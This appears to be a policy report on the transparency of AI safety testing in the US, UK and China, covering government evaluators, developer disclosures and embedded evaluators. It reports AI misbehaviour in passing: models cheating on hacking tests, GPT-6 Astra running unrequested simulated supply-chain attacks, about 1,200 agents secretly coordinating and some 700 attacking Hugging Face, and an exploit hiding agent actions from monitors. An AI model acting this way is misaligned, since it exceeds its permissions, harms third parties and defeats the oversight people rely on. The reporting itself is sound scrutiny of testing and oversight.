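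Khanna was most worried by reporting that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, a subject the Action Plan had specifically told it to study. An agency can therefore withhold a finding by leaving a topic out of a report it publishes, and readers unfamiliar with the earlier reports would not notice.

Khanna's letter is less reliable on CAISI's leadership. He wrote in one place that Fall had resigned and in another that the White House had reportedly ousted him. MeriTalk, citing Axios, reported a resignation in July.

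The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, the centre's NIST page still had the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as its news item.

### The line to the White House

The two former officials who told the Associated Press about CAISSI's informal reporting line asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Their account fits a more detailed one from October. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. That would have been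 around April, which might explain how Cairncross could give orders in June to an agency in another department.

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions on AI. The coordination problem was real. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the June export order, yet its results had little influence on the decision. Supporters of the move also told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

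Critics fear that the White House could change or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press didn't report a case of this, and the new arrangement would make one hard to detect. A centre that answers to the Commerce Department and publishes under its own name leaves a record when someone overrules it, but if its senior staff report informally to the White House, an official can discourage a finding before anyone writes it down. The simplest protection would be for the centre to publish regularly, because a missing report would be noticeable.

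### What UK AISI went on publishing

The UK AISI kept publishing through the same months, including on American models. In February 2026, its red team posted about an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July, the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability.

On 28 September the institute published findings that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks nobody had asked for, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victims will later install. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

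The attacks took place entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off, so the figures don't predict what an ordinary customer would see. They are still evidence that the model may attack targets outside its task if a customer gives it wide permissions.

UK AISI does not appear to have lost access to models by publishing this, since it also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November. This weakens one practical argument for secrecy, that developers will stop sharing models with a body that embarrasses them, though the example involves only one developer. UK AISI has shown that a government tester can publish critical findings about leading models, but it chooses what to publish and keeps much of its research private, so important findings may remain unpublished.

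### Classification, delay and silence

Suppose government testers get a model to write working attack code in 40 of 50 attempts by splitting the request into harmless-looking parts. They could publish the success rate and classify the exact prompts. They could tell the developer and hold the report until the developer has blocked the technique. Or they could stop publishing reports on any model. Officials can defend all of these on security grounds, but some keep far more information from the public than others.

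The security case for classification is strongest for dangerous details. The exact wording of an attack helps an attacker much more than its success rate does, and most customers need only the success rate. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators made the same division in August, when they asked the administration for an unclassified answer about its limits on AI models "with a classified annex if necessary".

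The objection to this secrecy is that outsiders can't check what an agency has classified. The agency may hide an embarrassing result along with a dangerous one, and other testers can't repeat an experiment without the method. A short public description of the type of attack would help those testers, though it would also help attackers a little.

Security researchers routinely delay publishing a flaw so that the developer can repair it before attackers exploit it. They often set a deadline of 90 days, because a developer may be slow to repair a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the Arlington testers had set a 90-day deadline when the conference ended on 26 October 2024, it would have passed on 24 January 2025. More than two years have now passed since the exercise, so a wish to give the companies time for repairs can't explain why the report is still unpublished.

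Waiting also works badly for a model that people can download, such as Llama. Meta can improve the next version but can't repair the copies already running on other people's computers. Those users need a warning so that they can add their own safeguards. Waiting for a repair also can't justify withholding the participants' complaint that parts of NIST's guide were too vague, because that complaint doesn't help attackers.

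The June instruction to CAISI looked like a delay, because officials reportedly tied it to the executive order. They were waiting for a government process rather than for a developer to fix something. The White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework under that order was final, but the Associated Press still found no reports in November. Officials could answer that putting the framework into practice takes longer than writing it. Without a date or condition for publishing again, outsiders can't tell whether publication has been delayed or has ended for good.

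The Pentagon offers the best argument for ending publication altogether. In 2026 its weapons-testing office removed all its public reports from its website. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Classifying individual details doesn't solve that problem, because each report may be harmless by itself. A hostile state could likewise use a series of CAISI assessments to learn which American models had the weakest safeguards and in which subjects.

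The argument for secrecy is weaker for AI models than for weapons. A foreign government can't easily test an American missile, but it can often open an account and attack a released model. Secrecy then mostly disadvantages people without the skill or money to run their own tests. Secrecy makes more sense for an unreleased model, or for tests with the safeguards off, which outsiders can't repeat. CAISI could still have published results on released models and withheld the rest.

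Critics of the Pentagon's decision suspected another motive. The office had already lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that its public reports help get dangerous faults fixed. Air Force Times points out that the law also requires the office to put its annual reports online. CAISI's work has no comparable basis in statute, but in both cases Congress loses an independent account of whether a product works as its maker claims.

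The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars and publish the data. The comparison is a good argument for publishing test scores but not jailbreak prompts, because attackers can use a detailed account of a jailbreak, whereas nobody can use a crash-test score to attack a driver.

CAISI's silence is harder to defend on grounds of secrecy because, according to its own page, the centre leads "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. An agency may keep unclassified work private for other reasons, such as a company's trade secrets, but it can't claim that the law on classified information forbids publication.

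### What developers could still publish

Officials gave the known instructions to CAISI, not to the companies whose models it tested. Accounts of the halt include no request to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to hide a result. The companies could still publish their own tests and, unless a contract or a secrecy rule prevented it, what CAISI had told them. OpenAI had done so in 2025, describing two flaws that American government testers had found in its products, as CyberScoop reported. Company representatives had also watched the Arlington exercise, so the owners of the four products could have disclosed flaws without waiting for NIST.

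Still, an instruction to an agency can change what developers disclose. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. The companies may have been deferring to the White House. But CAISI is much smaller than UK AISI, and it may have found less or asked for its findings to stay private. The missing results aren't evidence of pressure without something more direct, such as a message from an official asking a developer to leave one out.

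The critics quoted by the Associated Press feared influence in the opposite direction, with the government protecting companies from bad publicity. A developer whose model did poorly in a CAISI test benefits if the results go unpublished. One whose model did well loses an independent endorsement, and OpenAI was among the companies that wanted CAISI to keep its role. An unpublished finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that officials overruled an unwilling company.

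The June order could restrict developers more directly. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. According to Budd, the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A developer might never learn what the government found in its model. If it did, secrecy rules could stop it from telling its customers or an outside tester looking for the same flaw.

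## What developers publish, and how to tell state pressure from company secrecy

Developers can publish their own safety findings even when a government agency withholds its findings. A White House adviser has attacked the way Anthropic talks about risk, but no account of these disputes describes an official asking a developer to withhold or change a system card or research paper. This is only weak evidence that no official has asked, since the developer and the official might be the only people who knew. OpenAI and Anthropic set the documented limits on what evaluators may publish about their work inside the two companies.

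### The "fear-mongering" dispute

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that he wrote he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media quoted him describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He also wanted companies to be open about what they were building.

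David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to benefit a company. Sacks's theory is that Anthropic frightens politicians into passing strict rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot.

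Dario Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He complained of "inaccurate claims" without naming Sacks, though Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) linked the statement to him. Amodei pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

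The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups, because SB 53 puts no duties on a company it doesn't cover. It doesn't settle Anthropic's motive, since its leaders could sincerely fear AI and still profit from a reputation for caution. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took Sacks's core claim to be that talk of AI safety is a "mere commercial tactic". Clark's fears could be justified even if Anthropic benefits from such talk.

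Sacks's post was criticism rather than a request, since he did not ask Anthropic to withdraw the essay and his quoted words mention no penalty. System cards came up only over a separate complaint, that Anthropic's models were politically biased. Amodei replied that the cards for two recent models showed rapid progress towards political neutrality. Political criticism can therefore give a developer a reason to include more in a system card, not only less, though there is no evidence that Anthropic ran its neutrality tests because of the complaint.

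### Whether candour brings penalties

In June 2026, after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, used Anthropic's own warnings against it. He argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and asked the government to regulate it, so the company had to fix any flaw in Fable's safeguards, big or small. He wrote that keeping the product online instead was inconsistent with being a safety-first lab, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

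Sacks is right that a developer who calls a model dangerous should guard it well, but the duty ought to depend on what the model can do, not on how its developer described it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One warns that its model can break into well-defended networks and that someone will eventually get past the safeguards, while the other publishes a few benchmark scores. When researchers jailbreak both models, an official can quote the first company's warning as an admission but has nothing similar to quote against the second. Other developers who saw this would learn to publish less about the risks of their own models.

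Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy organisation, warned that the export order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models, Nolan reported. His worry has some support, because OpenAI received no such order for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on one hacking benchmark.

That contrast has other explanations. The government may have been responding to a model's ability rather than its developer's candour. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models on the market as the same risk, because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. The White House's request to limit GPT-5.6, which both sides considered roughly equal to Mythos, fits this explanation, although OpenAI got a request and Anthropic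 got a binding order. The order also followed Amazon's test, not a disclosure by Anthropic.

Officials may also have objected to Anthropic's manner. Willison (2026) quotes an Axios source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said that ending the dispute might take only an "attitude fix". If so, the company suffered for how it argued with officials rather than for what it had published. But according to Fortune (2026), Sacks, at least, still objected to its message after the controls ended, and repeated the charge of regulatory capture in August.

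Lawsuits could also penalise developers for being candid. ITPro reported that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". The suit would support this concern if the state took those incidents from OpenAI's own disclosures.

Developers still publish a great deal. Two months after the export order, Anthropic published a risk report of at least 77 pages. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 included examples of the model misbehaving in a simulation of internal use, and the company also published a card for GPT-6 Astra. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. If fear of penalties has had an effect, it would have to be on what these documents leave out.

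Omissions and weak arguments also have causes other than state pressure. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR learned that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", which covers everything from no chance to nearly even odds. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. These faults predate the Fable order, and METR attributes none of them to a government.

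### Who edits the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the talks covered having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

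Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. It redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

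These answers partly confirm the story, since Anthropic did want approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI's answer also doesn't fit a test of its monitoring system that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had run that summer. They found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

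By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have softened, according to one of Reuters' sources. A week later the company announced that six METR employees would get office space, company hardware and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's architecture (its internal design). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit with narrower access, still needs permission to publish.

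Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Both are plausible reasons to withhold it, but the same information can matter for judging risk. For example, a model's architecture can determine whether people can read its reasoning and notice when it plans to misbehave.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements are more restrictive, though Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees,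 and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But under the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can't publish it without independent proof, but can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

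### What METR left out

METR has described its redactions in unusual detail. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on a hacking test, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigate on its premises for six days.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Their private version included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of the name that one agent had given itself. The investigators say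 that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

METR's terms have varied a lot between projects. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had redacted from its evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) set out the terms it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Work | What outsiders could publish | What the company could do or did | Source |
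|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation | A report without some details | Details of a checklist, longer reasoning excerpts and background on an interim report came out | Sato |
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | A critical review | Anthropic could redact or veto it, and did neither | METR |
| Frontier Risk Report | An industry-wide report without company approval | Each company could redact its own information, or quit earlier without anyone announcing it | METR |
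| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | A broad summary | OpenAI could make redactions that the testers could not independently disclose | The Straits Times |
| Hugging Face investigation | A detailed report | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Wijk and colleagues |
| METR's embedded work at Anthropic | Assessments without prior approval | Anthropic can redact limited categories | CNA |

METR also chose to withhold some things. It sometimes left an unflattering claim out of the Frontier Risk Report when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It said its need for good working relationships influenced such decisions. While drafting the Hugging Face report, the investigators worried that they might deter developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions in both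 reports. A tester who depends on a company's goodwill can thus soften a report without government pressure.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A month earlier, The Information had reported that the company's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak, and its investigators told Balesni they suspected Greenblatt, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The investigators asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

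OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a 9 October statement, which Financial Express reproduced, the company referred to a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone, including them, for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

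The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had allegedly mishandled. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with the Hugging Face investigators, and he says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. Balesni had drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

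Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company had a real interest in stopping leaks, but the researchers also needed to talk to investigators it had invited. Neither side claims that a government asked for the dismissals. The dismissals may still reduce what outside evaluators learn, since Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties.

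### Four questions about a limit

When a developer restricts a tester or cuts a finding, four questions can help to separate government pressure from the company's own secrecy.

1. **Who first asked for the limit?** A dated message from an official before the company acted is the best evidence of pressure. A clause that the company wrote into its contract before officials took an interest suggests the opposite.
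2. **Did rivals receive the same request?** If an official asked several developers for the same thing, one company's peculiar habits can't explain it. Similar limits without a known request prove little, because rivals also share a fear of losing secrets.
3. **Does the limit protect trade secrets or spare someone political embarrassment?** A company has an obvious reason to hide a training method. It has less reason of its own to hide a result that embarrasses only an official. Details that would help an attacker don't distinguish the two explanations, because both a company and a government could want to hide them.
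4. **Does the limit end when the official's interest ends?** A company that restores access soon after officials withdraw a request was probably responding to them. A limit that remains may be the company's own, although a frightened company might also keep it in place as a precaution.

OpenAI's redactions from the Hugging Face report are a clear case of company secrecy. OpenAI agreed its right to redact with METR and Redwood at the outset, and no account mentions an official asking for redactions. The company cut reasoning excerpts and technical details, but the published report still disclosed that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack. Other developers have also insisted on redacting METR's work, again without any known government request. In its November agreement with Apollo, OpenAI kept a right to request redactions even though the White House's accord with developers then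 called for more independent evaluation.

A sceptic could object that OpenAI also chose which dates and questions the investigators could examine, and so kept other incidents out of the report. That may well have spared the company embarrassment, but wanting to avoid embarrassment would be the company's own motive rather than a government's.

Anthropic's decision to leave UK AISI out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 is much harder to classify. Outsiders can't tell who first asked for the limit, because the date of the White House's request is unknown. OpenAI received the same request, yet UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra. This is weak evidence that Anthropic made its own choice, because OpenAI may have shared Astra when the request didn't apply.

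Trade secrets are a weak explanation for treating American and foreign testers differently, since UK AISI had already tested Mythos 5. The distinction looks more like a government's concern than a company's. But it doesn't look like an attempt to avoid political embarrassment, because American testers could have found the same flaws.

Washington had reportedly dropped its request by 11 October. If Anthropic gave UK AISI its next comparable model before release, government pressure would become the likelier explanation for its refusal to share Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic refused again without a new request, its own caution would be the likelier explanation. Even then, Anthropic might have wanted to share less and found the White House's request convenient. Only its correspondence with officials could show how much each reason mattered.

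## How China controls the disclosure of flaws and researchers' foreign contacts

China has published binding rules on who must be told about a software flaw and when, whereas nobody has published the wording of the White House's request over British testers. Chinese officials supplement these rules with informal pressure and, according to press reports, limit where some AI researchers may travel.

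### What the 2021 rules require

Three Chinese bodies issued the rules in July 2021: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The rules took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) describes separate duties for three groups.

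| Group | Main duties | Fine for an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of hardware and software | Report flaws in their products to MIIT within two days, repair them and warn users | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Network operators | Check and repair flaws in their own systems | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 1 million for critical infrastructure |
| People and firms that find, collect or publish flaws | Follow the limits on publishing and on telling foreigners | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |

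The fines apply if an organisation refuses to correct a breach or the breach has severe consequences. A maker's report must give the product's name, model and version, along with the flaw's technical characteristics and likely harm, according to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards.

China's rules bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. A researcher who thinks the public needs to know sooner must assess the flaw with the maker and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which then handle publication. The rules also ban exaggerating a flaw's danger and releasing tools built to exploit it. During major national events, researchers need the police ministry's approval to publish any flaw.

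Researchers in China may not share details of an undisclosed flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai finds a flaw in a French company's router. She may tell the French company, but not the French government or a colleague at an American university. If the company does business in China, it then has two days to report the flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), so the Chinese government learns of it even if the engineer never contacts the government herself.

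Accounts differ on who else must report. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says the two-day deadline also applies to network operators. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, say it also covers flaws in products that a company uses but does not make. Duan and Xie say the deadline applies only to makers and the rules merely encourage everyone else to report, as does The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

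### Where the reports go

MIIT passes the reports to the police ministry and to China's national computer emergency team, which shares information about flaws with partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that one partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service. State hackers could therefore learn of a flaw before the product's maker has fixed it.

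The evidence that they use flaws reported under the 2021 rules is weaker. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the rules had "likely" contributed to a rise in Chinese groups' use of previously unknown flaws, but it had less than a year of data. Cary and Del Rosso also accept that the system probably helps Chinese security companies detect attacks.

The public now learns less about some flaws. The emergency team's database on industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Researchers may have been waiting for repairs, but Cary and Del Rosso suspect some makers never received the reports. One foreign firm told them it was reporting its own flaws to MIIT but receiving no reports of flaws others had found in its products.

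### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is a small logging program used in a great many devices and cloud services. The flaw became public on 9 December. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) heard of it that day from a third party, according to Reuters, as cited in ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

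On 22 December a Chinese newspaper, 21st Century Business Herald, reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on security threats. The ministry complained that the company had not reported the Log4j flaw promptly. The ministry itself published no statement, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*. Alibaba, which owns the Post, did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

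Alibaba Cloud said publicly the next day that its engineer had followed "industry norms" and that it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was. It admitted not telling the government in time and promised to improve its compliance, but did not mention MIIT or the suspension, the South China Morning Post reported.

Chen did not break the ban on telling foreigners about flaws, because the ban exempts a product's maker. It is less clear whether Alibaba Cloud broke the two-day rule, because Log4j was Apache's software and the Post noted that the rules only "encourage" companies to report flaws in other people's products. MIIT could have argued that the flaw was partly Alibaba Cloud's to report because the company's own services contained Log4j, but that argument does not appear in the quoted part of the ministry's complaint.

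The known penalty was the loss of a partnership with MIIT that served as official recognition of a company's skill, rather than one of the fines in the rules. Losing it could have cost Alibaba Cloud business. Experts quoted in Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch* called the penalty a warning to other technology companies. After the suspension, it would have been unwise for a company to assume that it could choose whether to report a flaw in someone else's product, even if the rules alone might have suggested so.

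In November 2026 MIIT's flaw-reporting platform organised a "self-discipline" pact and signed it with 17 other services that collect flaws. The pact covers how the services manage their users and collect, assess and publish flaws. IT之家's *360、阿里云等首批 18 家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) lists two Alibaba Cloud services among the signatories. Signing may have been voluntary, but the 2021 rules require such services to register with MIIT, so a company that declined would have been refusing its regulator.

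### Whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw

The reporting system covers at least some AI software. On 8 July 2026 MIIT warned on its platform that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was secretly sending information about users' location and identity to remote servers, according to HK01's *中國工信部稱AI編程工具Claude模型存在安全後門隱患 危害嚴重*. A developer had found the hidden code and described it on Reddit eight days earlier. The head of Claude Code said the code was an experiment to prevent unauthorised resale and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and that a new version would remove it.

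That warning concerned ordinary program code, while a jailbreak exploits the way a model responds to a prompt. Duan and Xie's summary of the 2021 rules does not mention AI models. The rules are written for faults that someone can locate in a particular version and repair, and jailbreaks often can't be handled that way. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in January 2026 that AI is harder to test than conventional systems and that traditional management mechanisms fit it poorly. An official could still argue that the rules apply because a chatbot is software and a jailbreak defeats its security.

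If the rules did cover jailbreaks, the ban on publishing before a repair could last indefinitely for a model that people have already downloaded. A tester in Beijing would be allowed to report a jailbreak of Claude to Anthropic but not to UK AISI. Nobody seems to have settled whether the rules apply to jailbreaks, so a cautious tester would probably follow them anyway.

### Advice and approval for foreign travel

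China began limiting researchers' foreign contacts before the 2021 rules. Cary and Del Rosso write that in 2017 the police ministry banned security experts from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had won large prizes for revealing flaws in widely used products. But a newspaper headline cited by Cary and Del Rosso uses the weaker word "discourages", so this ban too may have begun as advice. One Chinese security company said it would prioritize sending flaws to a database run by the Ministry of State Security.

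The reported measures for AI researchers have become stricter since 2025. That year The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, without banning it outright. The authorities were concerned about data leaks, technology theft and staff poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*.

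In 2026 Bloomberg reported that some people at private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad (carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country rather than their seniority, and those affected included founders, researchers and executives. Some AI engineers previously had to report their trips but did not always need permission. On 28 September, according to a summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips.

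All of Bloomberg's evidence for these limits comes from unnamed people. MIIT, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to its questions about the approval requirement, and the accounts do not quote a written order. Some people at private AI firms therefore probably need permission to travel, but it is not established that all DeepSeek's researchers do. The Financial Times separately reported a narrower restriction, in which the authorities barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta.

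None of these reports mentions safety testing, and the reasons they give are about losing technology and talent. Still, a researcher who needs permission for every trip will find it harder to meet foreign testers. She can talk to them online, but people are often more willing to discuss an unpublished weakness in person.

### What Chinese developers disclose and who tests their models

Chinese developers do disclose weaknesses in their models. In a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek reported that jailbreaks could make its R1 model produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning made such plans more practical. The company rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that an added risk-control system improved it. Anyone running a downloaded copy would have to provide such a system themselves.

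Outside researchers in China also test these models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe AI risks. An accompanying study tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and several American developers. The laboratory builds its own models, so it was partly assessing competitors.

Foreign testers need less cooperation from Chinese developers than from OpenAI or Anthropic, because they can download many leading Chinese models. In January 2025, the security company Cisco attacked DeepSeek's R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and all of them succeeded. CAISI reported later that year that a common jailbreak got a newer version of R1 to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026.

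A government can't easily stop foreigners from testing a model they have already downloaded. But their copy doesn't show them how the developer trained the model or monitors its own use of it.

In September 2026 Wang Lihong, an official at China's internet regulator, accused "some countries" of producing misleading test reports on AI models to discredit other countries' technology, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. She did not name a report in the remarks Global Times published. Her suspicion isn't absurd, since The Decoder also suspected a political motive in CAISI's account of DeepSeek. But if anyone can download a model, testers in other countries can check such results. A Chinese researcher who helped with a foreign test might still worry about how officials would view that help.

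### The two countries compared

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is the demand written? | Yes for software flaws; no published text for the reported travel limits | Yes for the June 2026 export order; no published text for the request over British testers |
| Can a company contest it in public? | Alibaba Cloud defended its engineer's conduct but promised to comply | Anthropic obeyed the export order and publicly disputed the reasons for it |
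| Can outsiders learn of it? | They can read the rules, but learn of individual cases mainly from the press | They learn from the press, the companies and members of Congress |

China publishes its rules on when a company must report a flaw, whereas the White House has withheld the text of its framework for testing AI models. But the Alibaba Cloud case suggests that a company can't rely on the published rules alone to know what MIIT expects.

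American companies can object more freely than Chinese ones. Anthropic contradicted officials in public while negotiating with them, and about 100 security professionals signed a letter against the order. American law forbids officials to coerce a company in order to suppress speech, although an excluded tester would struggle to enforce that rule. Chinese companies can challenge a fine in court, but that right would probably not have helped Alibaba Cloud much, because it had lost a partnership rather than money.

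In both China and the United States, outsiders depend heavily on people who talk to reporters, but these people face different risks in each country. An American official, speaking to Politico, defended the September request, and members of Congress wrote public letters about CAISI's missing reports. In the Alibaba Cloud case, the news came from a Chinese newspaper, and the company confirmed only its own lapse.

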